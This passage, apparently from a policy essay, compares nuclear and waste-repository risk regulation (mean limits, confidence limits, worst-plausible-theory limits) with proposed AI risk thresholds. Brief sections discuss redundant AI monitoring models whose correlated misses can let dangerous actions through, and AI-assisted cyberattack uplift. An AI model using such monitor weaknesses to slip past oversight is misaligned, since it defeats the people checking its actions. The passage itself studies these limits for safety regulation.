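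The operator then has to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. The operator does not have to search exhaustively for alternatives. The test is usually a sensitivity study, which repeats the calculation under a different assumption. If the plant no longer meets the guidelines under that assumption, the operator may have to add protection or monitoring.

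C would do well under these rules because its engineers could adopt the favoured theory as their model and report a mean of 10⁻⁶. They could also argue that the rival theory, which has a probability of 3%, is less well founded than the favoured one and so needs no sensitivity study. C fails a limit on the average only if its engineers include the rival theory in that average, and reactor analysts usually leave such theories out.

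An operator has to deal separately with hazards that analysts have left out of the calculation. It can extend the analysis, accept a stricter guideline, or argue that the missing hazards would not affect the decision. It can also design the change to avoid affecting the parts of the plant's operation that the analysis omits. The NRC knows of no method for calculating the effect of some influences on safety, such as how well the organisation runs the plant.

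The NRC therefore treats meeting the numerical guidelines as one of five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve safety margins and defence in depth, and come with a plan to monitor its effects. A safety margin is the gap between the conditions that engineers expect and those at which a component would fail, and it must be wide enough to allow for errors in the analysis and data. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that no single mistake leads to disaster. For example, the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building all hold back radioactive material, and emergency plans protect the public if these barriers fail.

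Operators must meet these requirements even when the calculated risk is low. The NRC does not accept the risk assessment as the only evidence that a plant keeps a reasonable balance between its layers, because the assessment cannot cover unforeseen failure mechanisms. The NRC also considered letting operators drop any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and did little to reduce risk. It chose instead to allow only small increases in risk, partly because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

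### Two pumps and one unknown number

Averages are easy to get wrong when one unknown affects several parts of a calculation. Suppose a reactor has two identical pumps and needs only one of them. Each has the same unknown probability of failing when needed, with a mean of 10⁻³. The probability that both will fail is higher than the product of the means, 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

In a simple version of the problem, the pumps come from a batch that is either good or bad. A good pump never fails, and a bad one fails 1% of the time. There is a 10% probability that the batch is bad, so the mean failure probability of each pump is 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³. Both pumps can fail only if the batch is bad, so the average probability of both failing is 0.1 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the product of the means. If one pump fails, the engineers learn that the batch is bad, and they should expect the other to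 fail 1% of the time rather than 0.1%.

Engineers more often describe an uncertain failure probability with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They state its width as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If the mean is 10⁻³ and the error factor is 10, the median is about 3.8×10⁻⁴ and the 95th percentile about 3.8×10⁻³. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40. With p for the failure probability of either pump, the average probability that both fail is

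E[p²] = (E[p])² × exp(σ²) = 10⁻⁶ × 7.1 = 7.1×10⁻⁶

The correct average is therefore about seven times the product of the means. A third identical pump would lower it to about 3.6×10⁻⁷, which is a twentyfold improvement, whereas multiplying the means would give a thousandfold one.

Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Drouin and colleagues devote an appendix to it. The correlation exists only in the engineers' beliefs, unlike the correlation produced by a common cause such as a flood that disables both pumps. Neither pump's failure affects the other, and someone who knew the true value of p could square it. The engineers don't know it, so they have to draw one value of p in each round of the simulation and use it for both pumps. The NRC lets operators skip this step only if they can show that doing so would not affect the decision.

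The same mistake is possible with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer has two copies of one monitoring model check every action, but is unsure how often that model misses a dangerous one. Squaring the average miss rate would understate the chance that both copies miss a dangerous action. Averaging the squares of the possible miss rates corrects this, but the result would still be too low if both copies tend to miss the same actions.

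### Expected harm from AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that AI companies define risk thresholds, and mentioned expected value as one possible form. A common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, lets a company hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. But Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

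Limiting the average requires a way to estimate harm from a model's capabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware, and break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate each quantity for attackers without AI. Experts then estimate how it would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder.

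For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. These ranges express ignorance, not the variation from one attack to the next. As in a reactor analysis, a simulation draws values from the ranges and calculates the annual harm. This produces a curve from which a regulator could take either a mean or a percentile. A companion paper applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, but according to Anterola and colleagues, human experts have validated the estimates of AI's effect for only one of them.

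In each draw, Murray and colleagues take all the values from a single expert, for much the same reason that engineers use one value of p for both pumps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% probability of success while another gives each 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives the whole attack a 25% chance of success. But multiplying each expert's own figures gives 1% for the first and 81% for the second, which average 41%.

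This precaution conflicts with another sensible one. Because companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no assessor estimates the total risk. But then nobody can observe whether experts who are pessimistic about one stage are also pessimistic about the next. If they are, multiplying the average estimates for each stage will understate the risk.

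Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to compare the cyber thresholds of different companies. For each type of attack they calculate

expected annual harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that a capable AI model adds 5,000 more. They assume that 60% of these succeed, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. At 4 million dollars each, the extra attacks cost 12 billion dollars a year.

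If the public has access to a model at that level, the estimated additional harm across ten types of attack is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from the Californian and New York laws, although the laws apply that figure to a single incident rather than a full year. To keep the yearly harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have.

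The 67.9 billion is an expected value over attacks, but it does not average over uncertainty about the inputs. The paper uses a single chosen value for each quantity and leaves the simulation of uncertainty to future work. Some of these values are very uncertain. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps of a ransomware attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% the paper uses. Using 8.4% for both types of attack that were assigned 60% would lower the total to about 52 billion.

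The conclusion that harm from public access exceeds one billion dollars still holds after this change. It also holds if total cybercrime costs only 100 billion dollars a year, the low end of the paper's range, or if AI-assisted defence cancels out all the extra harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks. But if all three were true, the total would be about 0.6 billion dollars. Checking assumptions one at a time doesn't show how likely that combination is, whereas a simulation that produced a true average would account for its likelihood.

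Anterola and colleagues propose triggering cyber safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figure. They use expected harm to explain why this capability matters, which is close to the role Koessler and colleagues recommended for it.

For biological weapons, they had the same formula but could not produce a figure. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the probability of completing one, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the probability of each stage, but they have no attacks to check their estimates against. A strict Bayesian could still average over the experts' beliefs, but the resulting number would consist almost entirely of their initial opinions. Anterola and colleagues' outline of a future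 biological threshold uses the 90th percentile of a simulation instead of an average. The threshold would apply when AI's effect on the probability of success exceeded a set ratio at that percentile.

### A small probability of a very dangerous system

A regulator who sees only B's average cannot tell that B might exceed the limit by a factor of 40. Averaging can therefore seem to hide bad news, because a theory that predicts a very high risk can still leave the average below the limit if the theory is given a 1% probability.

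The dangerous theory accounts for nearly all of B's average, and B would fail if that theory implied a harm probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 250. Similarly, the highest 5% of the pumps' possible failure probabilities account for about 40% of the mean. If the engineers were much less sure, with an error factor above roughly 220, the mean would be higher than the 95th percentile.

Under a limit of 10⁻⁴, a theory with a probability below 1 in 10,000 cannot by itself put a system over the limit, even if the theory implies harm on every run. This is the right result for someone who cares about expected harm, because such a theory adds less than 10⁻⁴ to the probability of harm.

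The harder problem is that the average depends on probabilities nobody can estimate well. B passes if the rival theory's probability is 1% and fails if it is 3%. Engineers can usually tell a likely theory from an unlikely one, but few could justify choosing 1% over 3% for a new kind of system. The same error would hardly matter for the favoured theory, whose probability would change from 99% to 97%.

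The average also includes only the dangers that somebody has put into it. Murray and colleagues set to zero the term that would normally represent routes to harm outside the model. They also warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare outcomes are extremely harmful, and recommend modelling such cases separately. A mean gives proper weight to the worst possibilities only if it includes them, and most of the means calculated for AI so far leave them out.

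A regulator can't decide what to do next from the average alone, even if it is correct. A and B have similar averages, but more research would not lower A's estimated risk, while a good test of B's rival theory could remove nearly all of B's estimated risk or show that B should not run. B's developer may prefer not to run the test, since B already passes. A regulator can partly address this by examining where the estimated risk comes from. The NRC wants comparisons with its guidelines to rest on an understanding of what contributes most to the result and how robust those contributions are. For B, such a breakdown would identify the rival theory as the main source, and the regulator could make testing it a condition of approval.

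## Limiting chance and requiring confidence as well

System B passes a limit on the average, so its developer doesn't need to find out whether the dangerous theory of B is true. A regulator can change that by setting two numbers, for example a maximum harm probability of 10⁻⁴ and a minimum confidence of 99.5% that the true value is no higher. B's engineers are only 99% sure that B meets the harm limit, so B fails until they learn more.

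### What the second number adds

Systems can fail a two-part limit for different reasons, and what the developer should do next depends on the reason. Suppose A's engineers found that its harm probability had risen to 2×10⁻⁴ and were certain of the new figure. A would fail because it causes harm too often. More research would only confirm the figure, so the engineers would have to change A or restrict its use.

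B fails for lack of evidence. On the theory its engineers favour, B is a hundred times safer than the limit demands, and a redesign might fix a problem that doesn't exist. If the rival theory is right, B causes harm in one of every 250 runs, so about 175 test runs without harm would halve that theory's probability and bring the engineers' confidence to 99.5%. (This assumes that B behaves in tests as it does in use.)

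The average alone does not show which of these remedies a system needs. A two-part limit also lets regulators choose the two numbers on different grounds. How often a well-understood system may cause harm depends on what people will accept in return for its benefits. How sure its developer must be depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with waiting for more evidence. In AI, Anterola and colleagues' outline of a biological threshold comes close to this form because it uses the 90th percentile of a simulation. Nuclear engineers have much longer experience with such limits.

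### Strength against earthquakes

A pump may survive one earthquake and fail in another with the same peak acceleration, because the frequency and duration of the shaking differ. Engineers treat this variation as chance. They are also unsure how strong the pump is, since they rarely shake one until it breaks.

They describe the pump with three numbers. The median capacity is their best estimate of the acceleration at which the pump has a 50% probability of failing. βR measures the variation between earthquakes, and βU measures ignorance about the median capacity. Both are standard deviations of the natural logarithm of the capacity.

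From these the engineers calculate an acceleration with the awkward name "high confidence of low probability of failure". At this acceleration, they are 95% confident that the pump has at most a 5% probability of failing:

capacity = median × exp(−1.65 (βR + βU))

The factor is 1.65 because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.65 standard deviations below its centre. The engineers apply it twice, once in case the pump is weaker than they think and once in case the earthquake is unusually damaging.

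With a median of 0.9 g (0.9 times the acceleration of gravity), a βR of 0.25 and a βU of 0.35, the result is 0.9 × exp(−0.99), or 0.33 g. The best estimate of the failure probability at 0.33 g is about 4 in 100,000. If the pump is as weak as the 95% confidence bound allows, the probability is 5 in 100. The average over all possible strengths is about 1 in 100.

An engineer who cared only about the average would arrive at almost the same acceleration. The combined uncertainty is √(0.25² + 0.35²) = 0.43, and the 1% point of the averaged curve is 0.9 × exp(−2.33 × 0.43), which is also 0.33 g. This agreement depends on βR and βU being similar in size. If the combined uncertainty were still 0.43 but all of one kind, the two-part formula would give 0.44 g, while the 1% point would stay at 0.33 g.

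Even where the two methods agree, the separate βs help engineers decide what to do. Suppose the plant needs a capacity of 0.45 g. The engineers could make the pump 40% stronger, which would raise the median to 1.26 g and the two-part capacity to 0.47 g. They could also test pumps of the same type, which could reduce βU but not βR. If the tests confirmed the median and cut βU to 0.15, the capacity would rise to 0.47 g without any change to the pump. If the tests instead revealed a lower median, the engineers would know they had to strengthen the pump.

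A 5% probability of failure is not low in itself, but earthquakes this strong are rare at most plant sites. For new reactor designs, the NRC expects the plant as a whole to meet this standard at 1.67 times the shaking assumed in the design.

### Fifty-nine runs of a cooling model

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, cooling water escapes and the metal cladding around the fuel heats up. US rules cap the cladding's temperature at 2,200°F (1,204°C). Engineers calculate the peak temperature with a computer model, but they know many of the model's inputs only roughly, such as how fast heat passes from the metal to the steam.

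One accepted method is to run the model repeatedly, drawing every uncertain input at random each time, and to look at the hottest result. A single run has a 95% probability of falling below the 95th percentile of all possible results. The probability that 59 independent runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, so the probability that at least one exceeds it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95.15%

If the hottest of 59 runs stays below 2,200°F, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would too. They call this the 95/95 rule. With 58 runs, their confidence would be just under 95%.

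In the 95/95 rule for reactors, the first 95 is a percentage of the possible results, which differ mostly because engineers don't know the right inputs and partly because the state of the plant varies. The second 95 allows for sampling error when engineers run only a small number of simulations. The rule therefore doesn't combine a maximum for chance with a minimum for confidence, although it looks as if it does. Engineers can reduce the sampling error by running more simulations. With 93 runs they may use the second-hottest result instead of the hottest, and with many thousands they could find the 95th percentile almost exactly, but they would know no more about the reactor than before.

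A small sample also makes the rule stricter than it sounds. On average, the hottest of 59 runs is at about the 98th percentile, so an engineer who can do only 59 runs usually has to meet a tougher standard than one who can do thousands.

### Plutonium in a salt bed

The US government buries waste from its nuclear weapons programme in a layer of salt 655 metres below New Mexico. The waste is mostly tools, clothing, rags and sludge containing small amounts of plutonium and other long-lived elements, and the salt slowly closes around it. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether the site will contain the waste well enough for 10,000 years. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998) announced the first approval, and Congress requires the agency to repeat the review every five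 years.

The plant is a good test of two-part limits because DOE calculated chance and ignorance separately. The EPA described the calculation in *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments*, part of its review of DOE's application. Total releases over 10,000 years must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a set quantity, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that quantity.

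The quantity depends on how much waste is in the ground. For plutonium, americium and uranium it is 100 curies (a measure of radioactivity) for every million curies buried. DOE expected to bury 3.44 million curies, so the limit is 344 curies if only plutonium escapes. If several substances escape, analysts express each as a fraction of its own limit and add the fractions:

release in "EPA units" = Q₁ / (L₁ × C/10⁶) + Q₂ / (L₂ × C/10⁶) + …

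Here Q is the number of curies of a substance that escape, L is the limit for that substance per million curies buried, and C is the total buried. The two limits are then 1 unit and 10 units.

Analysts expect no release at all if people leave the site alone. The danger is that someone looking for oil or gas drills through the waste, long after everyone has forgotten it. DOE treated such drilling as chance and described it with six random variables:

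- the time until the next borehole
- where it hits the site
- which waste containers it passes through
- whether it reaches pressurised brine underneath
- how the drillers plug it afterwards
- whether anyone is mining nearby

DOE treated uncertainty about the site's physical properties as ignorance. It gave probability distributions to 57 of these properties, including the permeability of the sealed shafts. The EPA notes that DOE separated chance from ignorance largely for computational reasons, and that the ignorance group also included quantities with no single true value, such as the permeability of a rock layer, which varies from place to place.

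The computer first drew one value for each of the 57 unknowns, which together described one possible version of the site, and calculated how brine would flow and gas pressure would build up there. It then simulated 10,000 futures for that version, each with a random series of boreholes, and added up the releases the boreholes caused in each future. If releases totaled more than 0.2 units in 200 of these futures, the chance of exceeding 0.2 units was 2%. Repeating this for every release size produced a curve.

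Each such curve shows only the effect of chance, because the site's properties are held fixed. DOE then drew a new set of 57 values and repeated the process. It produced three groups of 100 curves from a total of three million futures. The spread between the curves shows how much ignorance about the site matters.

DOE chose the number of curves to satisfy a rule much like the one for reactor cooling. Under EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006), there must be enough curves that the highest has at least a 95% probability of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves. Setting 1 − 0.99ⁿ equal to 0.95 gives n slightly above 298, so at least 299 curves are needed. The rule makes it likely that EPA will see extreme cases, but it doesn't require the highest curve to meet the release limits.

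The table gives results from the original application. The limits apply only at releases of 1 and 10 units.

| Release over 10,000 years, in EPA units | Chance of exceeding it: 99th percentile of the 300 curves | Chance of exceeding it: highest of the 300 curves | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 61% | None |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 7.8% | None |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.05% | None |
| 1 | Below 0.01% | 0.02% | 10% |
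| 10 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 0.1% |

The highest chance of exceeding 1 unit on any curve was 1/500 of the limit. Only two of the 300 curves included any future that exceeded 1 unit, and none included a future that exceeded 10 units. With 10,000 futures per curve, the calculation could not detect chances below 1 in 10,000.

The EPA questioned 58 of DOE's inputs and remained concerned about 24, so it made DOE repeat the whole calculation with values the EPA had chosen. The calculated releases rose slightly but stayed at less than a tenth of the limits.

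### What the 95% refers to

The legal test requires DOE to show "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that the mean of all possible curves meets the release limits. With 300 curves available, the EPA could instead have set a true two-part limit, such as requiring at least 95% of the curves to show less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 1 unit.

To do this, DOE averaged the 100 curves in each group, which gave three mean curves. It used the differences between these curves to calculate an upper 95% limit on the true mean, then compared that limit with the permitted chances at 1 unit and 10 units.

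This 95% covers sampling error in the mean but not ignorance about the site. If DOE had computed 30,000 curves, the three means would have nearly coincided and the upper limit would have dropped almost to the mean, although nobody would have learned anything about the salt. If DOE had used a wrong distribution for one of the 57 unknowns, all three means would have shared the error, so comparing them could not have revealed it. The final rule (Federal Register, 1996) defines the population of curves as those that analysts can generate from the parameter values used in the assessment. According to the proposed rule (EPA, 1995), the purpose of the confidence requirement is that a mean that meets the limits should still meet them if someone recalculates it from fresh samples.

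A test of this kind would draw 300 values for B from the engineers' two theories. About three would come from the rival theory, and the mean would probably be near 4×10⁻⁵. With enough draws, the mean would get as close as needed to the true average of 4.1×10⁻⁵, so B would pass even though the engineers still gave the rival theory a 1% probability.

A limit on the mean chance can be more or less lenient than a two-part limit, depending on where it is set. Leaving sampling error aside, suppose 29 of the 300 curves put the chance of a release above 1 unit at 100% and the rest put it at zero. The mean would be 9.7%, which is within the limit of 10%, but the site would fail a rule that 95% of curves must comply. At 10 units, where the limit is 0.1%, the mean is the stricter test. If one curve put the chance at 100% and the rest put it at zero, the mean would be 0.33%, more than three times the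 limit, whereas a 95% rule would allow 15 such curves.

The calculation leaves out some ignorance. The EPA saw no reasonable way to predict how society and technology will change over 10,000 years, so it told DOE to assume that people will keep drilling at the past century's average rate, using today's methods. It set the chance of mining at 1 in 100 per century. The curves show what would follow if these assumptions held, and the confidence level does not reflect doubt about them.

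### Why the EPA chose the mean

In 1995, the agency considered three ways of judging the curves. It preferred the mean, which counts every curve, including the worst, because nobody can know which one describes the real site. It thought the median less suitable because it gives less weight to curves with high releases, especially those that break the limits.

The EPA also considered other percentiles. It thought that those at or below the 50th would not give enough confidence that the site protects public health, and that it would be "extremely difficult to justify any specific higher value". The agency did use 95% for sampling error, on the grounds that statisticians commonly accept it.

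Someone had suggested a fourth approach, in which DOE would vary the unknown properties and the random drilling together and produce a single curve. The EPA thought this had the advantage that nobody would have to choose between the mean, the median and a percentile. But the single curve is the mean curve, so anyone using this approach would be choosing the mean without saying so. It would also be harder to see which unknowns caused a bad result, which was the EPA's objection.

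In deciding whether to approve the site, the EPA intended to consider the quality of the data, the experts' judgements and the peer review as well as the numbers. It also had separate requirements for safeguards such as engineered barriers and long-term monitoring.

### Wrong inputs in the latest review

EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022), the fourth and latest recertification, shows what a confidence limit on the mean can miss. On DOE's mean curve, the release with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded was 0.069 units, against a limit of 1, and the release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded was 0.75 units, against a limit of 10.

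The EPA disagreed with several inputs behind these figures. DOE had put the probability that drillers would fill an abandoned borehole with one continuous plug at 40%, up from 4%, by counting only boreholes in an area where the law requires such plugs to protect potash deposits. The EPA pointed out that the waste lies under a patch without valuable potash, where drillers could probably get a waiver. The most important errors in DOE's chemical database had led it to underestimate, by about a factor of ten, how much of some radioactive elements would dissolve in brine. DOE had also assumed that half of the plutonium would be in a less soluble form, although recent research suggested that the more soluble form would dominate.

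When the EPA changed all these inputs together, the two releases rose to 0.17 and 1.8 units, about 2.4 times DOE's figures. They were still less than a fifth of the limits, and the agency recertified the site. Some of DOE's other assumptions were pessimistic. DOE abandoned one section of the repository after an accidental release in 2014 contaminated part of the site, but in the calculation it treated that section as full of waste. It also assumed that empty tunnels would stay open for 10,000 years.

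The 95% confidence limit could not have revealed the errors in the chemical database, because every sample relied on the same database. EPA staff found them by checking the chemistry. The site stayed within the limits because it had a wide margin. EPA told DOE not to use the uncorrected 2019 calculation as a baseline for later ones. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, the next application was due by 26 November 2026.

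### Mean or median at Yucca Mountain

The EPA returned to the median when it wrote rules for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury spent reactor fuel. In 2001 it limited a nearby resident's yearly radiation dose to 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years, and judged compliance by the mean projected dose. (Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts thought analysts could assess the site for about a million years.

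In 2005 the agency proposed a second limit of 350 millirem a year for the period from 10,000 to a million years. It proposed judging compliance by the median because it was concerned that a few extreme simulations could dominate the mean over such a long time. Nevada and other critics objected that the site could then pass even if nearly half of the simulations exceeded the limit, by any amount.

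Suppose 60% of simulations gave a dose of 10 millirem and 40% gave 1,000. The median would be 10, far below the proposed limit, but the mean would be 406, above it. A limit on the median is in effect a two-part limit with a confidence level of 50%.

The agency had rejected the median for the New Mexico site because it discounts the worst results, but at first favoured it for Yucca Mountain for much the same reason. Which view is right depends on where the extreme results come from. If they represent real possibilities, ignoring them exposes people to a known danger. If they come from deliberately pessimistic guesses about the very distant future, a mean gives those guesses too much influence. But analysts can correct an exaggerated guess at its source, whereas a median also discards extreme results that rest on good evidence. The EPA's final rule of 2008 lowered the second limit to 100 millirem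 and used the mean for both periods.

The choice would probably not have changed the outcome. In DOE's licence application, the highest mean dose over a million years was about 2 millirem a year and the highest median about 1. The government stopped funding the project before the NRC decided whether to license it.

### An arbitrary level and a neglected tail

Regulators who set a two-part limit have to choose both a maximum probability of harm and a required confidence level, and critics can call either choice arbitrary. Against the confidence level, they can quote the EPA's own remark that no particular high percentile is easy to justify. They can also point out that a dangerous system does not change when its developer's confidence rises from 94% to 96%.

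They can also derive a confidence level from the costs of mistakes. Let L be the cost of allowing a system that turns out to exceed the limit, K the cost of holding back one that turns out to be safe, and c the confidence that the system is safe. Allowing it is the better choice if (1 − c) × L is less than c × K, which means

c > L / (L + K)

If wrongly allowing a system is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding one back, the required confidence is 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the required confidence rises to 99%. A regulator can justify the confidence level it requires by stating this ratio.

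The more serious objection to this defence is that L depends on how dangerous the system turns out to be. Exceeding the limit by a factor of two is much less harmful than exceeding it by a factor of a thousand, so no single confidence level is right for both. System C is the extreme case, since it passes at 95% confidence however dangerous it would be under the rival theory.

Bank regulators had a similar problem. They used to set capital requirements by "value at risk", a loss that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time, which does not reflect how large the rarer losses might be. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, changed its market risk rules to use the average of the worst 2.5% of losses instead. A safety regulator could likewise limit the average harm probability over the worst 5% of the engineers' beliefs. For C this average is 6×10⁻³, sixty times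 the limit.

Another fix is to require more confidence for greater dangers. The release limits in New Mexico already treat chance in a similar way, requiring a release ten times as large to be a hundred times less likely. For ignorance, a regulator could allow at most a 5% probability that the harm probability exceeds 10⁻⁴, 0.5% that it exceeds 10⁻³, 0.05% that it exceeds 10⁻², and 0.005% that it exceeds 10⁻¹. A system that met all four conditions would have an average harm probability of at most 2.8×10⁻⁴, whereas the first condition alone would allow an average as high as 5%.

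The simplest fix is to limit the average as well. For the New Mexico site, the EPA requires both the mean and the median to comply with its rules on groundwater and on doses to individuals. For an AI system, a limit on the average would account for how bad the dangerous theories are, and a confidence requirement would make developers investigate theories that a limit on the average alone would let them leave untested. This combination is more defensible than a confidence requirement alone, which a system can meet if it is very likely safe, even if it would be catastrophic otherwise.

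Like a limit on the average, all of these repairs depend on someone's estimate of how probable the dangerous theory is.

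## Limiting the worst theory that remains plausible

Some philosophers and statisticians think that nobody should assign a theory a single probability when the evidence is as thin as it is for B's rival theory. A regulator who agrees can instead judge a system by the worst plausible theory about it. B then fails if the rival theory counts as plausible.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if a marble drawn at random is red than one that pays the same if it is blue. They also prefer a ticket that pays if the marble is not red to one that pays if it is not blue.

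No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who wants to maximise expected winnings and prefers the red ticket to the blue one must think red is more likely than blue. They must then also think "not blue" is more likely than "not red", so they should have preferred the "not blue" ticket in the second choice.

The problem comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Both favoured tickets have known odds, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "not red", while the odds of the other two depend on how many marbles are blue. Ellsberg thought such choices were deliberate and orderly, even though no set of probabilities fits them. Leonard Savage's axioms imply that people should act on a single set of probabilities, but Savage also broke them when Ellsberg tried the bets on him.

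Choosing this way is not reasonable just because people do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than many assume. It also describes a rival explanation, that people suspect that anyone who offers them a bet has rigged it.

A better argument for doing without a single distribution is that the evidence often doesn't determine one. Suppose engineers know only that a system's harm probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If they treat equal ranges of probability as equally likely, the average is 5×10⁻⁴, and the system fails a limit of 10⁻⁴. They could just as well describe the system by the number of runs per harmful event, which is between a thousand and a million. If they treat equal ranges of that number as equally likely, the average harm probability is 6.9×10⁻⁶, and the system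 passes. Giving equal weight to each factor of ten produces a third average, 1.4×10⁻⁴, even though the engineers know the same thing in all three cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an argument of this kind to the philosopher Jake Chandler. Defenders of single distributions reply that the choice of scale reflects real knowledge. Sometimes it does, but engineers who have no reason to prefer one scale would be claiming knowledge they don't have.

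### Upper and lower probability

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed representing such a state of mind by a credal set, which contains every probability distribution the person has not ruled out. He distinguished this state from being unsure of one's own opinions. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that someone may judge quite clearly that on the available evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

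The statistician Peter Walley developed the mathematics in a book of 1991. For any event, the lower probability is the smallest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, give the standard definitions. With C for the credal set and A for the event,

lower probability of A = min P(A), upper probability of A = max P(A), over all P in C

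The upper probability of an event is also 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains one distribution for each possible number of blue marbles, from 0 to 60.

| Ticket pays $100 if the marble is | Lower probability | Upper probability | Lowest expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 | $0 |
| Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 | $67 |
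| Not blue | 1/3 | 1 | $33 |

Someone who judges each ticket by its lowest expected payout will choose red over blue and "not red" over "not blue", as Ellsberg's subjects did.

A credal set also lets a person have little confidence in both an event and its opposite. With a single distribution, anyone who gives "this system is dangerous" a probability of 2% has to give "this system is not dangerous" a probability of 98%. Someone who has hardly examined the system might prefer to say that the evidence supports neither claim and give both a lower probability near zero. Walley thought people in this position should be free to refuse both sides of a bet.

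### The rule applied to B

A regulator who limits the worst plausible theory requires the upper probability of harm, which is the highest probability under any plausible theory, to be below the limit. If both of B's theories are plausible, its lower probability of harm is 10⁻⁶ and its upper probability is 4×10⁻³, so B fails.

Adding every weighted average of the two theories to the set does not change the result. These averages all lie between 10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻³, so the highest is still 4×10⁻³. A system that passes on its worst theory will therefore pass the same limit on the average, whatever the weights. This helps when a developer and a regulator cannot agree on the weights.

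Engineers who can rule out some weights may use a narrower set. If they put the rival theory's probability between 0.5% and 5%, B's average harm probability is between 2.1×10⁻⁵ and 2.0×10⁻⁴. B still fails, because the upper figure is about twice the limit. If they narrow the range to between 0.5% and 2%, the upper figure drops to 8.1×10⁻⁵ and B passes.

Computer scientists use the same rule to check whether software meets a probability limit. *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, 2021) extends methods for systems that move between states at random, where engineers know only a range for each move's probability. Suppose an AI agent's run has 50 steps, each with a probability of harm between 10⁻⁷ and 3×10⁻⁶. At the middle of that range, the run's probability of harm is about 8×10⁻⁵, which is within the limit, but the upper probability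 is 1.5×10⁻⁴, so the agent fails. Termine and colleagues found that such a check is no more complex to compute, overall, than one with exact probabilities. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) also applies credal sets to the theory of AI licensing.

### How to build the set

Wilson and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators give ranges. A regulator can collect ranges from several experts and include every value within at least one expert's range in its set of probabilities. If one expert says 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and another says 2×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁴, the upper probability is 3×10⁻⁴. This gives the more pessimistic expert a veto, so it helps that Wilson and colleagues also want assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is. Levi thought sets of probabilities suited divided groups because an average hides the disagreement and may be a figure that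 nobody in the group believes.

A set of probabilities can be wide even when every expert gives an exact figure. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 dangerous action in 10,000. If nobody knows how the misses are related, the probability that both miss could be anything from zero to 1%. The upper probability, 1%, is a hundred times the figure for independent monitors.

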